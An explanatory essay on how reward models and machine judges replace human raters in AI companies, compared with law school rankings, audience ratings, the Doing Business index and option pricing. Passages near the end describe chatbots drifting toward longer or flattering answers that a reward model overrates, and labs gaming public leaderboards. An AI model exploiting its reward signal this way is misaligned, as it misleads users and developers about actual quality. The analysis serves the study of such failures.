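# How Models of Human Preference Come to Replace the People They Summarize Inside Organizations

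## What a preference model is and whose judgments it summarizes

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts what people would prefer, approve or do. Companies that build chatbots and other AI products use these models to supply the signal that shapes a system's behavior during training, and later to compare finished versions. In both cases, the model stands in for people the company would otherwise have to hire, survey or observe.

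Suppose a team wants to compare an old and a new version of a chatbot. It sends the same few thousand prompts to both, has a preference model score each pair of answers, and finds that the new version's answer scores higher 57% of the time. The team moves the new version forward without anyone having read the answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta computes a number of this kind, the "reward model win-rate", for its social chatbots, alongside human comparisons and live experiments. The 57% seems to show that most people would like the new chatbot better, but its meaning depends on whose judgments the preference model summarizes and what those people were asked.

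A reward model learns from human choices or reactions to give a response a numerical score. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's last layer so that the model outputs a single number for a given prompt and response. A machine judge is a language model with instructions to grade outputs in place of a human rater. The instructions can be very plain. In one prompt from *Judging with Confidence* (2025), the judge receives a question and two responses and must answer with one letter, A or B. In one variant, the verdict must be "from the perspective of a regular person, not an expert". A user simulator is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to act as a customer, user or survey respondent. It produces behavior, such as a reply, a complaint or a purchase, rather than a grade. Each of these yields a proxy, a measurable quantity that a team uses in place of the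 thing it cares about.

The same model can be used for both training and evaluation. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics do essentially the same job, since both score generated text by how good it is, even though researchers in the two areas rarely cite each other.

### The people and the question

Turning people's judgments into a score starts with hiring. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which relied on about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI selected them partly for how well their labels agreed with those of its own researchers. The paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" also includes the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room,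 and OpenAI's customers, who supplied the prompts. Most of those customers came off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

More recent collections are much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, drew on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, and required degrees for science questions and work experience for programming. But the annotators were unevenly spread, with about 57% of those for general questions in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom. Some companies also learn from users who press a thumbs-up button or keep chatting. This feedback comes from the product's real users, but the people who press buttons may differ from those who never do.

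The choice of people changes the answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowd workers with screened experts on the same pairs of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this as a floor, because unanimous pairs are the easier ones. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, took two reward models and searched for written criteria that would reproduce their scores. One model had learned from people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from experts on the company's policies. The criteria for the ordinary users put a high value on concrete, usable content "even if minor inaccuracies", while those for the experts centered on accuracy and following instructions. (The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the people do not account for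 all of the difference.)

Annotators' judgments also depend on the options and instructions they are given. Wang and colleagues' annotators chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert points out that the number of grades and the presence of a tie option both change the data. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labelers to reward epistemic humility, and its researchers suspected that this was partly why the finished model hedged on simple questions. Labs normally keep such instructions private, according to Lambert, so an outsider who sees the behavior usually cannot trace it to the instructions.

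Even a careful rater is a proxy for the person who made the request. The InstructGPT researchers asked labelers to infer what the author of each prompt had wanted, and acknowledged that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts". A labeler who reads a request for a firm email to a landlord does not know the landlord, the lease or what happened last month. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings from people who had taken part in a conversation, and then from outside annotators who were told to respond as if they were those people. A company that goes back from a preference model to paid raters therefore gets human judgments again, but from people who are still standing in for its users.

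### From answers to labels

Raters disagree, but a training set usually needs one label per comparison. The InstructGPT team mostly used one rater per comparison, which saved money but hid the disagreement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per comparison. They discarded any item that a rater had marked as having no valid response, then kept the three ratings closest to each other. They dropped the item if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. Tied items stayed in the public dataset but were not used to train the reward model.

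Suppose five raters give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favor the second response. The three ratings closest to each other are +2, +2 and +1, and their average of 1.67 rounds to +2, or "Response 2 is better". That label doesn't reflect the view of the rater who thought the first response was much better. Many pipelines also discard the strength of the preference. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

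This sort of cleaning also makes the raters appear to agree more than they did. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, Wang and colleagues report 0.89 after filtering, which they attribute partly to the filtering. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored every rating in an earlier dataset from the same series and got 0.39. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because raters in the earlier dataset scored each response separately, but the gap still suggests that filtering raises measured agreement.

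Some of the discarded disagreement must be noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged the same pair twice picked the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of those where their first preference had been slight. But Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples across two datasets, and traced most of them to taste or to ambiguous requests. For example, one person wants a 50-word answer about a gift and another wants 350 words, and neither is mistaken. When the researchers trained reward models on such data, the models scored the two responses about as far apart when people were split as when they agreed. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority label did not fix this.

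### From labels to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing because only the gap matters, so a reward of 3.2 means little by itself. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

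Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 60 prefer A. The best fit sets sigmoid(r_A − r_B) to 0.6, so r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. This gap would be the same however strongly each person felt about their choice. The table below shows three hypothetical populations in which each person picks the response that is better for them, with benefits on an arbitrary scale.

| Population | Benefit of A over B for the 60 | Benefit of B over A for the 40 | Average benefit of A over B | Fitted gap |
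|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.02 | 0.41 |
| Two opposed camps | 5 | 5 | +1.0 | 0.41 |
| Mild majority, strong minority | 1 | 5 | −1.4 | 0.41 |

A system that always picks the higher-scoring response gives everyone A. When people are nearly indifferent, this does almost no harm. When there are two opposed camps, the same 40 people get the response they like less every time. In the last row, always giving A makes people worse off on average, even though the reward model's score is the same in all three rows.

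*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case of the last kind. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who depend on it. Income affected the customers' choices, but the model was not given that information, a situation the paper calls hidden context. The company has also adopted a voting rule without choosing it. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that under hidden context the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons each response would win against the alternatives.

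Better fitting can recover only part of the missing information. If one person answered the same question many times, how often their answer changed would show how strongly they felt. But when different people each answer once, the data mixes this wavering with disagreement between people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as a reward model for a "mythical user" and calculate how bad it can get. Suppose benefits range from 0 to 1, and a person who gets the full benefit from A and none from B picks A 99.3% of the time. With one comparison per user, every training method then has some population for which the best achievable average benefit is about 2.5 times what the method delivers. The standard method can do considerably worse. These are worst cases over all conceivable populations, not estimates for any actual product.

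Fitting the model also gives people unequal influence. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows, for a simplified model of preferences, that the standard method weights each user by the variance of their choices, p(1 − p), averaged over pairs. Users with the firmest views therefore count least. On a single pair, a user who picks A 60% of the time would get a weight of 0.24, and one who picks it 99% of the time would get about 0.01.

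### From scores to an average

Finally, the team averages over prompts. A 57% win rate may reflect a small improvement everywhere, or a large one in casual chat together with a decline in medical questions. Averages can also hide the effect of who did the rating. In Jha's data, the experts and the crowd ranked six chatbots identically despite their disagreements over single answers. With ten chatbots spread over the same range, and so closer together, Jha calculates an 86% chance that switching raters would change at least one chatbot's rank. A reward model also learns from single labels, where the disagreements do not cancel out as they can in an average.

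They also don't cancel across groups of users. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with survey answers and found that the models consistently favored the opinions of some demographic groups. Different models tended to favor the same groups, so averaging several models would probably not remove the bias. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes the mathematical point that a guarantee about average benefit for the whole population does not carry over to its subgroups.

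The average typically goes to a product team that had no part in hiring the raters or writing their instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise the average, without any person reading it.

### Why companies use proxies anyway

The practical case for preference models is strong. A chatbot in training produces far more answers than people could rate in time. Human data is expensive, too: Lambert puts a typical contract at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. Jha's machine judges, by contrast, each made 5,000 judgments in 49 to 122 minutes on one workstation. A fixed reward model also applies the same standard next month as today, which human raters do not. (For machine judges this holds only while the setup stays fixed. When Jha changed nothing but the output format, one judge's verdicts matched its earlier ones on just 47% of items.)

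Proxies can also be reasonably accurate. In the InstructGPT project, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose judgments they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. By that measure, the model was nearly as good as asking a second contractor from the same pool.

### Reward signals in 2025 and 2026

In the basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the chatbot learns by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Sodhi and colleagues describe reward models trained on millions of human judgments as the main mechanism in RLHF. Several other signals are now used alongside these models.

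Developers do not need a preference model when a computer can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. These "verifiable rewards" do not help judge the pace of a story or the tone of an apology.

For open-ended tasks, a language model can make the comparisons that people used to make, which is called AI-generated feedback. Two widely used datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, were built this way with OpenAI's GPT-4. Wang and colleagues object that such data can be no better than the model that labeled it, and that GPT-4 tends to favor its own answers. They also observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest models.

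Another option, the written grading rubric, has spread quickly. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula. A rubric lists weighted criteria, a machine judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a medical answer must name the warning signs (weight 5), give a dose limit (3) and use plain language (2), an answer that omits only the dose limit earns 7/10. Developers can read such a reward line by line, unlike a bare score. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which observes that rubrics "are quietly becoming reward functions", cites relative gains of up to 31% on a health benchmark over simpler grading. It also stresses that a rubric is still a proxy, and that a badly written one can score a dishonest answer above an honest one.

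Models increasingly write the rubrics too. In *Rubricon* (2026), an automated system generates and refines the criteria, and one of Google's Gemini models checks answers against them to train a smaller model. The same Gemini model then grades the trained model, but with rubrics that human experts wrote.

These pipelines still use human choices, but the choices can be old. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which come with written human critiques. A large language model drafts reference rubrics for some of the examples. The other 48,000 comparisons come from existing collections, including one Anthropic assembled in 2022, whose raters chose between that year's chatbots.

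## How rankings and indicators gain power over the organizations they measure

Organizations let summary scores direct their work long before anyone trained a reward model. The most closely studied case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which has ranked graduate and professional schools annually since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder began studying the rankings when they were still fairly new, so long-serving staff could describe their work before and after. In the interview *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland recalls that a former dean had told her how much the numbers were affecting law schools.

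*Engines of Anxiety* (Espeland and Sauder, 2016) draws on observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators. VanZandt (2017), a law professor, notes in *Review of Engines of anxiety* that only 33 of the interviewees were faculty members and that Espeland and Sauder spoke to people at top-tier schools twice as often as to people at bottom-tier ones. VanZandt also found little in the book about whether the rankings changed what students learned.

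Espeland and Sauder call it reactivity when people change what they do because someone is measuring them. Their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity* traces it to two mechanisms, commensuration and the self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Commensuration and self-fulfilling prophecy

Commensuration turns different qualities into amounts of one thing. Kaidesoja (2022), in *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings*, gives the law school formula as it stood in 2014: 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for placing graduates in jobs and 15% for faculty resources. The magazine standardized each component, multiplied it by its weight, added the results and rescaled the total to a maximum of 100. The weights determined how much of one component could offset another, so a school that lost five points on reputation could make up for it by gaining ten on placement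 (5 × 0.40 = 10 × 0.20). The formula had no term for teaching quality or for a school's ties to its region, so improvements in either added nothing to its score.

The magazine used one formula for all law schools instead of first sorting them by mission. Espeland observes in the interview that schools lost points for trying to train public-service lawyers or admit people whom the profession had kept out. The single scale also produces very fine distinctions. *Rating the Rankings*, a 2009 article by Espeland and Sauder for general readers, reports that a tenth of a point on one criterion could change a school's rank or tier.

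Law school rankings can be self-fulfilling, turning trivial differences between schools into real ones. Suppose two practically equal schools are ranked 49th and 52nd. Some applicants with high test scores choose the "top 50" school, and some employers recruit there first. A year later, its entering class has better scores and its graduates have better jobs, both of which count in the ranking formula. The lawyers, judges and professors who fill in the reputation survey cannot know nearly 200 schools in detail, so many probably rely on what they remember of last year's list. Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, tested part of this process with admissions statistics and found that a school's rank affected both who applied and whom the school admitted.

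### Budgets, admissions and jobs

To improve their rankings, many law schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for the people who might fill in the reputation survey. Administrators told Espeland and Sauder in interviews that they would rather have spent the money on salaries, scholarships or lower tuition. Most admitted they hardly read the brochures other schools sent them, and one dean put them straight into the recycling. Schools also moved scholarship money from students in need to students with high scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Some placed admitted students with lower scores in part-time or night programs, whose students did not count toward the LSAT figure used in the rankings.

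The work of career offices also changed. Staff who had counseled students and cultivated employers now spent much of their time tracking down every graduate to record their job status. They sometimes had to choose between advising a student to wait for a better job and having that student count as employed on the reporting date. VanZandt retells the book's story of a career services officer whose school fired her after dropping two places in the rankings.

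The meaning of "employed" changed too. Before the rankings, schools typically counted only jobs in law, according to Good Authority's interview *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016). Then some schools noticed that neither U.S. News nor the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, had defined the word, and they began to count graduates who drove taxis or worked in fast food. Schools that kept the old definition fell in the rankings, and many switched even though they thought the new figure was useless. Reported employment rates approached 100% in weak job markets, and some graduates later sued.

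### Why schools obeyed a measure they thought poor

Organizations can often satisfy an outside evaluator on paper without changing how they work. Sociologists call this decoupling, and a school might do it by appointing a rankings committee and ignoring its advice. *The Discipline of Rankings* (Sauder and Espeland, 2009) examines why law schools could not do this. It attributes their difficulty partly to the rankings being public and annual, which let everyone see the result of ignoring them. Staff and students had also begun to judge themselves by the rankings, which made it hard for schools to keep the pressure out.

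Deans resisted at first. Espeland argues that they failed because they couldn't control where applicants chose to go. Each applicant had very little power, but thousands of them consulted the same ranking, and their choices affected the next one. Even a dean who thought the ranking worthless had to deal with students, employers and trustees who used it. Competition added to the pressure, because a school that stayed the same could fall in the ranking when others improved.

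Over time the rankings also changed who held administrative jobs. Search committees asked candidates for dean what they would do about the school's rank or reputation. Associate deans had to gather the data, and Sauder saw people who were good at managing numbers taking over those positions. He suspects that later deans felt less torn than the ones he interviewed because they had never run a school without rankings, though he calls this an open empirical question. VanZandt notes that many faculty members who detested the rankings used them to decide whom to hire.

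Interviews are good evidence of how a measure enters into decisions but weaker evidence of how much it changed, because law schools also faced rising costs and a poor job market, and people under pressure may blame the most visible cause. The rankings also helped applicants who were about to spend a great deal of money by giving them a comparison that the schools had not offered. Espeland and Sauder acknowledge that this was why people wanted the rankings.

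### What the boycott changed

In November 2022 Yale Law School, then ranked first, announced that it would stop giving data to U.S. News. One of its complaints was that the ranking formula effectively counted graduates on Yale's own public-interest fellowships as unemployed, according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* (2023). Of the 14 top-ranked schools, only Chicago and Cornell planned to keep taking part. More than 60 schools eventually joined the boycott, according to legal commentator Lat's *The New U.S. News Rankings* (2023).

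Espeland and Sauder had recommended a boycott in their book, but VanZandt had dismissed the idea, arguing that the magazine would estimate the missing figures and the school would probably drop in the rankings. This time the magazine ranked every school, including those that boycotted, using data the ABA already required schools to publish. It also discarded the boycotting schools' reputation ratings of other schools, Higher Ed Dive reported in 2023.

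They did win a new formula. Lat lists the main changes:

| Component | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Employment after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| Passing the bar exam at the first attempt | 3% | 18% |
| Passing it eventually | none | 7% |
| Ratings by academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Ratings by lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Entrance test scores | 11.25% | 5% |
| Undergraduate grades | 8.75% | 4% |

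If school A leads school B by 20 points on reputation, B leads A by 20 points on jobs and bar passage, and they are otherwise equal, the weights decide which ranks higher. The old weights were 40% for reputation and 17% for jobs and bar passage, which put A ahead by 20 × 0.40 − 20 × 0.17 = 4.6 points. The new weights are 25% and 58%, which put B ahead by 20 × 0.58 − 20 × 0.25 = 6.6 points, although neither school has changed. In the actual rankings, Duquesne rose 40 places in one year and the University of Hawaii fell 44. Yale and Stanford, both boycotting the rankings, tied for first.

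A commentator quoted by The Harvard Crimson in 2023 concluded that schools have "a tremendous amount of leverage" over the metrics. That seems right for the most prestigious schools acting together. But *U.S. News* kept publishing its rankings, and schools still cared about them. *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* (Moody, 2026) reports that colleges sent out a wave of press releases in the fall of 2026 celebrating their results, including some colleges that had slipped. Withholding data can still hurt a school that lacks Yale's name. *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings* (Wooten, 2026) reports that several of the highest-ranked high schools around Buffalo fell thousands of places when New York State did not let the magazine have results from Advanced Placement courses.

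### Audience ratings

Law school rankings score the organization itself, whereas a preference model stands in for many people whom the organization serves but does not meet. The closest precedent for such a model is the audience rating in broadcasting.

Commercial television networks sell advertisers the attention of viewers, which neither side can observe directly. Both rely on a third company, usually Nielsen in the United States, which records viewing in a sample of households and uses the results to estimate viewing nationwide. Ien Ang, a media scholar, argues in *Desperately Seeking the Audience* (1991) that this "television audience" exists only through the measurement. With the television on, real viewers iron, argue, fall asleep or watch a program they dislike because someone else chose it. Ratings reduce all of this to whether a person is watching. Broadcasters planned for the measured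 audience because they could count, compare and sell it. Ang found a similar drift at public broadcasters in Europe, which sold little or no advertising and had set out to serve viewers as citizens.

Philip Napoli, in *Audience Economics* (2003), distinguishes three audiences. The predicted audience is a forecast, and American networks sell much of their advertising on it months before the programs air. The measured audience is what the ratings company later records, and it determines whether the network owes advertisers compensation. The actual audience is the people who watched. Payments depend on the first two, so a network has strong reasons to care about the actual audience only as far as it appears in the ratings.

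A new way of measuring could change the size of the measured audience without any change in viewing. In 1987 Nielsen switched its national ratings from a combination of television-set meters and written diaries to "people meters", on which each member of a household pressed a button to register as watching. The networks' ratings fell, and the networks disputed the new numbers. A similar dispute arose in 2004, when Nielsen was bringing people meters to local markets and early results showed smaller audiences for some programs popular with Black and Latino viewers. Napoli argued that such measurement questions affect the diversity of what people get to watch, because an undercounted group is worth less to broadcasters.

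Ang's argument is an interpretation of how broadcasters thought, and it can overstate how much ratings governed their decisions. Executives also relied on instinct when commissioning programs and kept some on air for prestige. Ratings were incomplete, but they came from fresh observations of real households, whereas the human choices used to train a reward model can be years old.

### Ending an indicator: Doing Business

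The World Bank's Doing Business index is one of the few influential indicators that its publisher has withdrawn. From 2003, the Bank's annual reports compared how easy national regulations made it to run a company, and they later ranked up to 190 economies. Bank staff asked local lawyers, accountants and other specialists how many steps, days and fees a standardized, hypothetical company would face. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) found little relation between those answers and what real firms reported in surveys.

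Governments worked to improve their rank anyway. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) describes officials who set up special units to do this and changed rules that the index covered. India's government publicly aimed for the top 50, and the country climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of these reforms probably helped businesses, but no one could tell from the rank alone which ones did.

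The Bank continued to publish the index despite criticism of its method. In 2013 an independent panel that the Bank had appointed recommended dropping the overall ranking, but the Bank kept it. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologized to Chile, whose position in the ranking had moved largely because the Bank had changed its method. He left the Bank that month, and the next edition came out on schedule.

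The World Bank ended its Doing Business index in September 2021 over data tampering. It had paused publication in August 2020 after reports of irregularities in the data, and then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. WilmerHale's report, which the Bank released the day it ended the index, found that staff had altered China's figures in the 2018 edition under pressure from senior officials, keeping the country in 78th place instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the officials named, disputed the findings. The index's successor, Business Ready, gives separate scores and has no overall ranking.

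The World Bank took 18 years to discontinue its Doing Business index. The decisive finding was that altered data had moved one country seven places in one edition, which mattered much less than whether the index described business conditions at all. But an institution has to answer for altering data because that is misconduct, while it can more easily tolerate a weak proxy, particularly when its staff, readers and clients have all built work around it.

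### Where the analogy with preference models holds and where it fails

Like the law school formula, a reward model commensurates different qualities. It combines accuracy, warmth, length and caution into one score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. *U.S. News* publishes its weights, so a dean can see how much a point of reputation adds to a school's score, whereas a reward model's weighting of these qualities is implicit in its parameters. Sodhi and colleagues therefore had to search for written criteria that would reproduce the model's scores.

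The score also lets people who have not read the answers make comparisons. Espeland says in the interview that results look "much more factual and much more certain" to people far from those who produced them. She is talking about university administrators, but a product team that receives only a win rate is in the same position. Sauder adds that people in meetings are under pressure to settle on the number and move on, because nothing would get done if they examined every figure.

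Small differences can have large consequences in both law school rankings and chatbot comparisons. Sauder thinks a law school's change of one rank means very little, while a change of ten might mean something. Two equally good chatbots compared on 2,000 prompts could easily produce a 51% win rate by chance. If a company releases any chatbot that scores above 50%, that one point has the same sort of effect as the line between 50th and 51st place.

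Business schools have half a dozen prominent rankings. Espeland and Sauder think this leaves business schools freer than law schools, because the rankings disagree and no single one defines a school's standing. A company could likewise consult several reward models, but that helps little when they share the same biases, as the models studied in *Reward Model Perspectives* tended to.

The analogy is weakest on outside pressure. Deans obeyed the rankings because a magazine they did not control published them and applicants acted on them. A reward model's scores are usually private, so users cannot choose a chatbot by its score the way applicants chose a school by its rank. (A model may still change the people it predicts in other ways, which is the subject of performativity.) The company that uses the model normally owns it too, so its product team is much freer than a dean, because the company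 can retrain or discard the model without asking anyone.

The same privacy removes the pressures that corrected the older measures. Yale knew its rank and could read the formula it objected to. Advertisers and networks have opposing financial interests in every rating, and after congressional hearings in 1963 the American industry set up a council to audit the ratings services. A preference model inside an AI company usually faces no such opposition. The people whose preferences it summarizes rarely know it exists, let alone that it may have misjudged them, and they have no data to withhold in protest.

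Public leaderboards, which rank chatbots by visitors' votes, are an exception. AI companies respond to them rather as law schools respond to rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on one such leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

With a private reward model, the gaming happens during training. At a law school, someone had to think of counting graduates who drove taxis as employed, and someone had to agree to do it. Some of those people told two sociologists that they were uneasy about it. But if a reward model scores longer or more flattering answers higher than they deserve, training pushes the chatbot toward such answers without anyone proposing it, so nobody has a decision to be uneasy about. The team sees a rising score, which looks the same as the improvement it hoped for.

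## How a model can change the people it predicts

Law schools changed because their deans could see the ranking. A model can also change people who never see it, if someone acts on its predictions. Suppose a preference model overestimates how many users like a cheerful tone, so the company makes its chatbot more cheerful. Users get used to the tone, and more of them say they like it in the next survey. The estimate was too high when the company acted on it, but it may be about right by the time anyone checks.

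This is an example of performativity, in which a model changes the world it describes, making the world fit the model better or worse. The term goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who in the 1950s called an utterance "performative" if it does something instead of reporting something, such as "I apologize". The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics in 1998. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie 2006) quotes his view that economics "performs, shapes and formats" the economy rather than just observing it. Callon used "economics" to mean any activity aimed at understanding or equipping markets, whether or not academics do it.

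### How option prices moved toward a formula

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined Callon's idea using a well-known formula for pricing call options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, the strike price, until a given date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton refined the reasoning behind it. In an idealized market, a trader can copy the option's returns by buying shares partly with borrowed money and constantly adjusting the amounts of both. The option must then cost the same as the copy, because otherwise someone could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and profit without risk.

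Four of the formula's five inputs are fairly easy to look up. The fifth is volatility, or how much the share price fluctuates. For a one-year option to buy a $100 share at $100, with an interest rate of 5%, the formula gives $10.45 if volatility is 20% a year and $14.23 if it is 30%. Traders can also use the formula to calculate volatility from an option's price. If that option sells for $14.23, its "implied volatility" is 30%. Options on the same share with the same expiry date should all have the same implied volatility, because volatility is a property of the share.

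Real prices did not fit the formula at first. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first organized exchange devoted solely to options, opened on April 26, 1973. In recollections that appear in MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, the trader Mathew Gladstein found prices that day 30 to 40% above those Scholes and Merton had calculated for him. He phoned Scholes and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked the figures and persuaded him that the market was overpricing options, and Gladstein ran to ask his firm for more money to sell them.

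Black began selling traders sheets of prices calculated with the formula. Subscribers learned to look for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, say 25% and 30%, and to buy the one with the lower volatility and sell the other. Buying raised the price of the cheaper option and selling lowered the price of the more expensive one, so these trades pushed the market toward the uniform pattern that the formula assumed. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that by the second half of the 1970s the remaining differences were too small to matter economically.

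The formula also influenced regulation, in what MacKenzie calls "a delightfully direct loop of performativity". Black and Scholes assumed that traders could borrow the whole cost of the shares they bought, which US rules forbade. The rules later allowed options dealers to do this, as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the amounts given by the formula.

### How prices moved away again

In the 1980s, large investors used the same reasoning to protect themselves against falling share prices. A put option, which gives the right to sell at a set price, works as insurance but is expensive. Investors could copy one more cheaply by following the Black-Scholes method, which meant selling more as prices fell. The formula assumes that these sales don't affect the market. That holds for a single investor, but when many investors sell at once, they push prices down, and the lower prices require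 further sales.

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6% in a day. The index futures that these investors mostly traded fell 29%. Under the formula's assumptions about share prices, the probability of a 29% fall was about 1 in 10^160. Implied volatility had been uniform across strike prices in the years before the crash, but it has varied with the strike price ever since.

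MacKenzie distinguishes models that people merely use from models whose use changes what happens. A product team merely uses a preference model if it consults the model and then releases the version it would have released anyway. When use has an effect, it can make the model more accurate, which MacKenzie calls "Barnesian" performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, or less accurate, which he calls counterperformativity. Use of the Black-Scholes formula probably made it more accurate until the 1987 stock market crash. To the extent that trading to replicate put options worsened the crash, use of the formula then made it less accurate.

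People can also make a model less accurate by exploiting it. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies let financial firms download the software that rated bundles of mortgages and other debts. MacKenzie and Bamford describe how firms searched for the highest-yielding bundle that would still earn a high rating, in effect the riskiest one. Subprime mortgage securities later defaulted at around a hundred times the rates the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006, although those assumptions had been defensible on past experience. Training a chatbot against a reward model automates a similar search for outputs that score well.

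### How much of this the formula caused

The formula came into use just as the Chicago exchange opened. Brokers had previously sold options as one-off contracts, often to members of the public, but the exchange let professionals compete to buy and sell standard contracts. MacKenzie and Bamford concede that this competition could have lowered prices without the formula, and that no one can say exactly how much the copied put options contributed to the 1987 crash. The evidence is strongest for implied volatility, because Black's instructions to his subscribers show how using the formula would have produced the pattern economists later found.

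Some critics doubt that "performativity" is the right word. Maki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, objects that a formula affects prices through ordinary causes, whereas saying "I apologize" is itself an apology. MacKenzie and Bamford agree. The sociologist Healy (2006) worries that the claim can be too easy to satisfy. Markets consist of things people do, so in a trivial sense people "perform" any theory they use in a market.

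Another objection is that the formula was correct and traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie replies that prices would then have stayed close to the formula after the 1987 crash. A skeptic could answer that the crash taught traders that enormous falls do happen. But MacKenzie cites research showing that prices have since departed from the formula by more than the actual behavior of shares can explain.

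He thinks that not every formula could have become true through use. One that gave half or double the price would have cost its users money, and they would have dropped it. Preference models face a weaker check, because a person who has grown used to a cheerful chatbot loses no money by it, and no trader can profit from noticing that the original estimate was wrong.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the idea into mathematical form. Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In their framework the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce once a company has deployed that model. Retraining means choosing the model that has the lowest average loss (a measure of its errors) on the data that the last model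 brought about:

θ_next = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with data z drawn from D(θ_current)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data from the people it has influenced returns the same model. It is then the best available description of those people.

Suppose 30% of users like a cheerful tone before a company deploys its chatbot. The company's model is a single number, an estimate of that share, and the company makes the chatbot cheerful in proportion to it. Users adapt to the chatbot, so the share in the next survey is 0.3 + 0.5 × the last estimate.

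| Estimate in use | Share who like a cheerful tone afterwards | Error in the estimate | Change from the original 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 45% | 52.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 52.5% | 56.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |
| 60% (limit) | 60% | 0 | 30 points |

The model's estimates of the share of users who like a cheerful tone rise from 0.30 to 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, approaching 0.60. The team sees its error halve with every retraining, while users move further from where they started. The model eventually predicts users' preferences accurately, but it has changed those preferences. It would be equally accurate if 60% of users had liked a cheerful tone all along, so the team cannot detect the change from accuracy alone. The team would need a record of preferences from before deployment or a comparable group of people who had not used the product.

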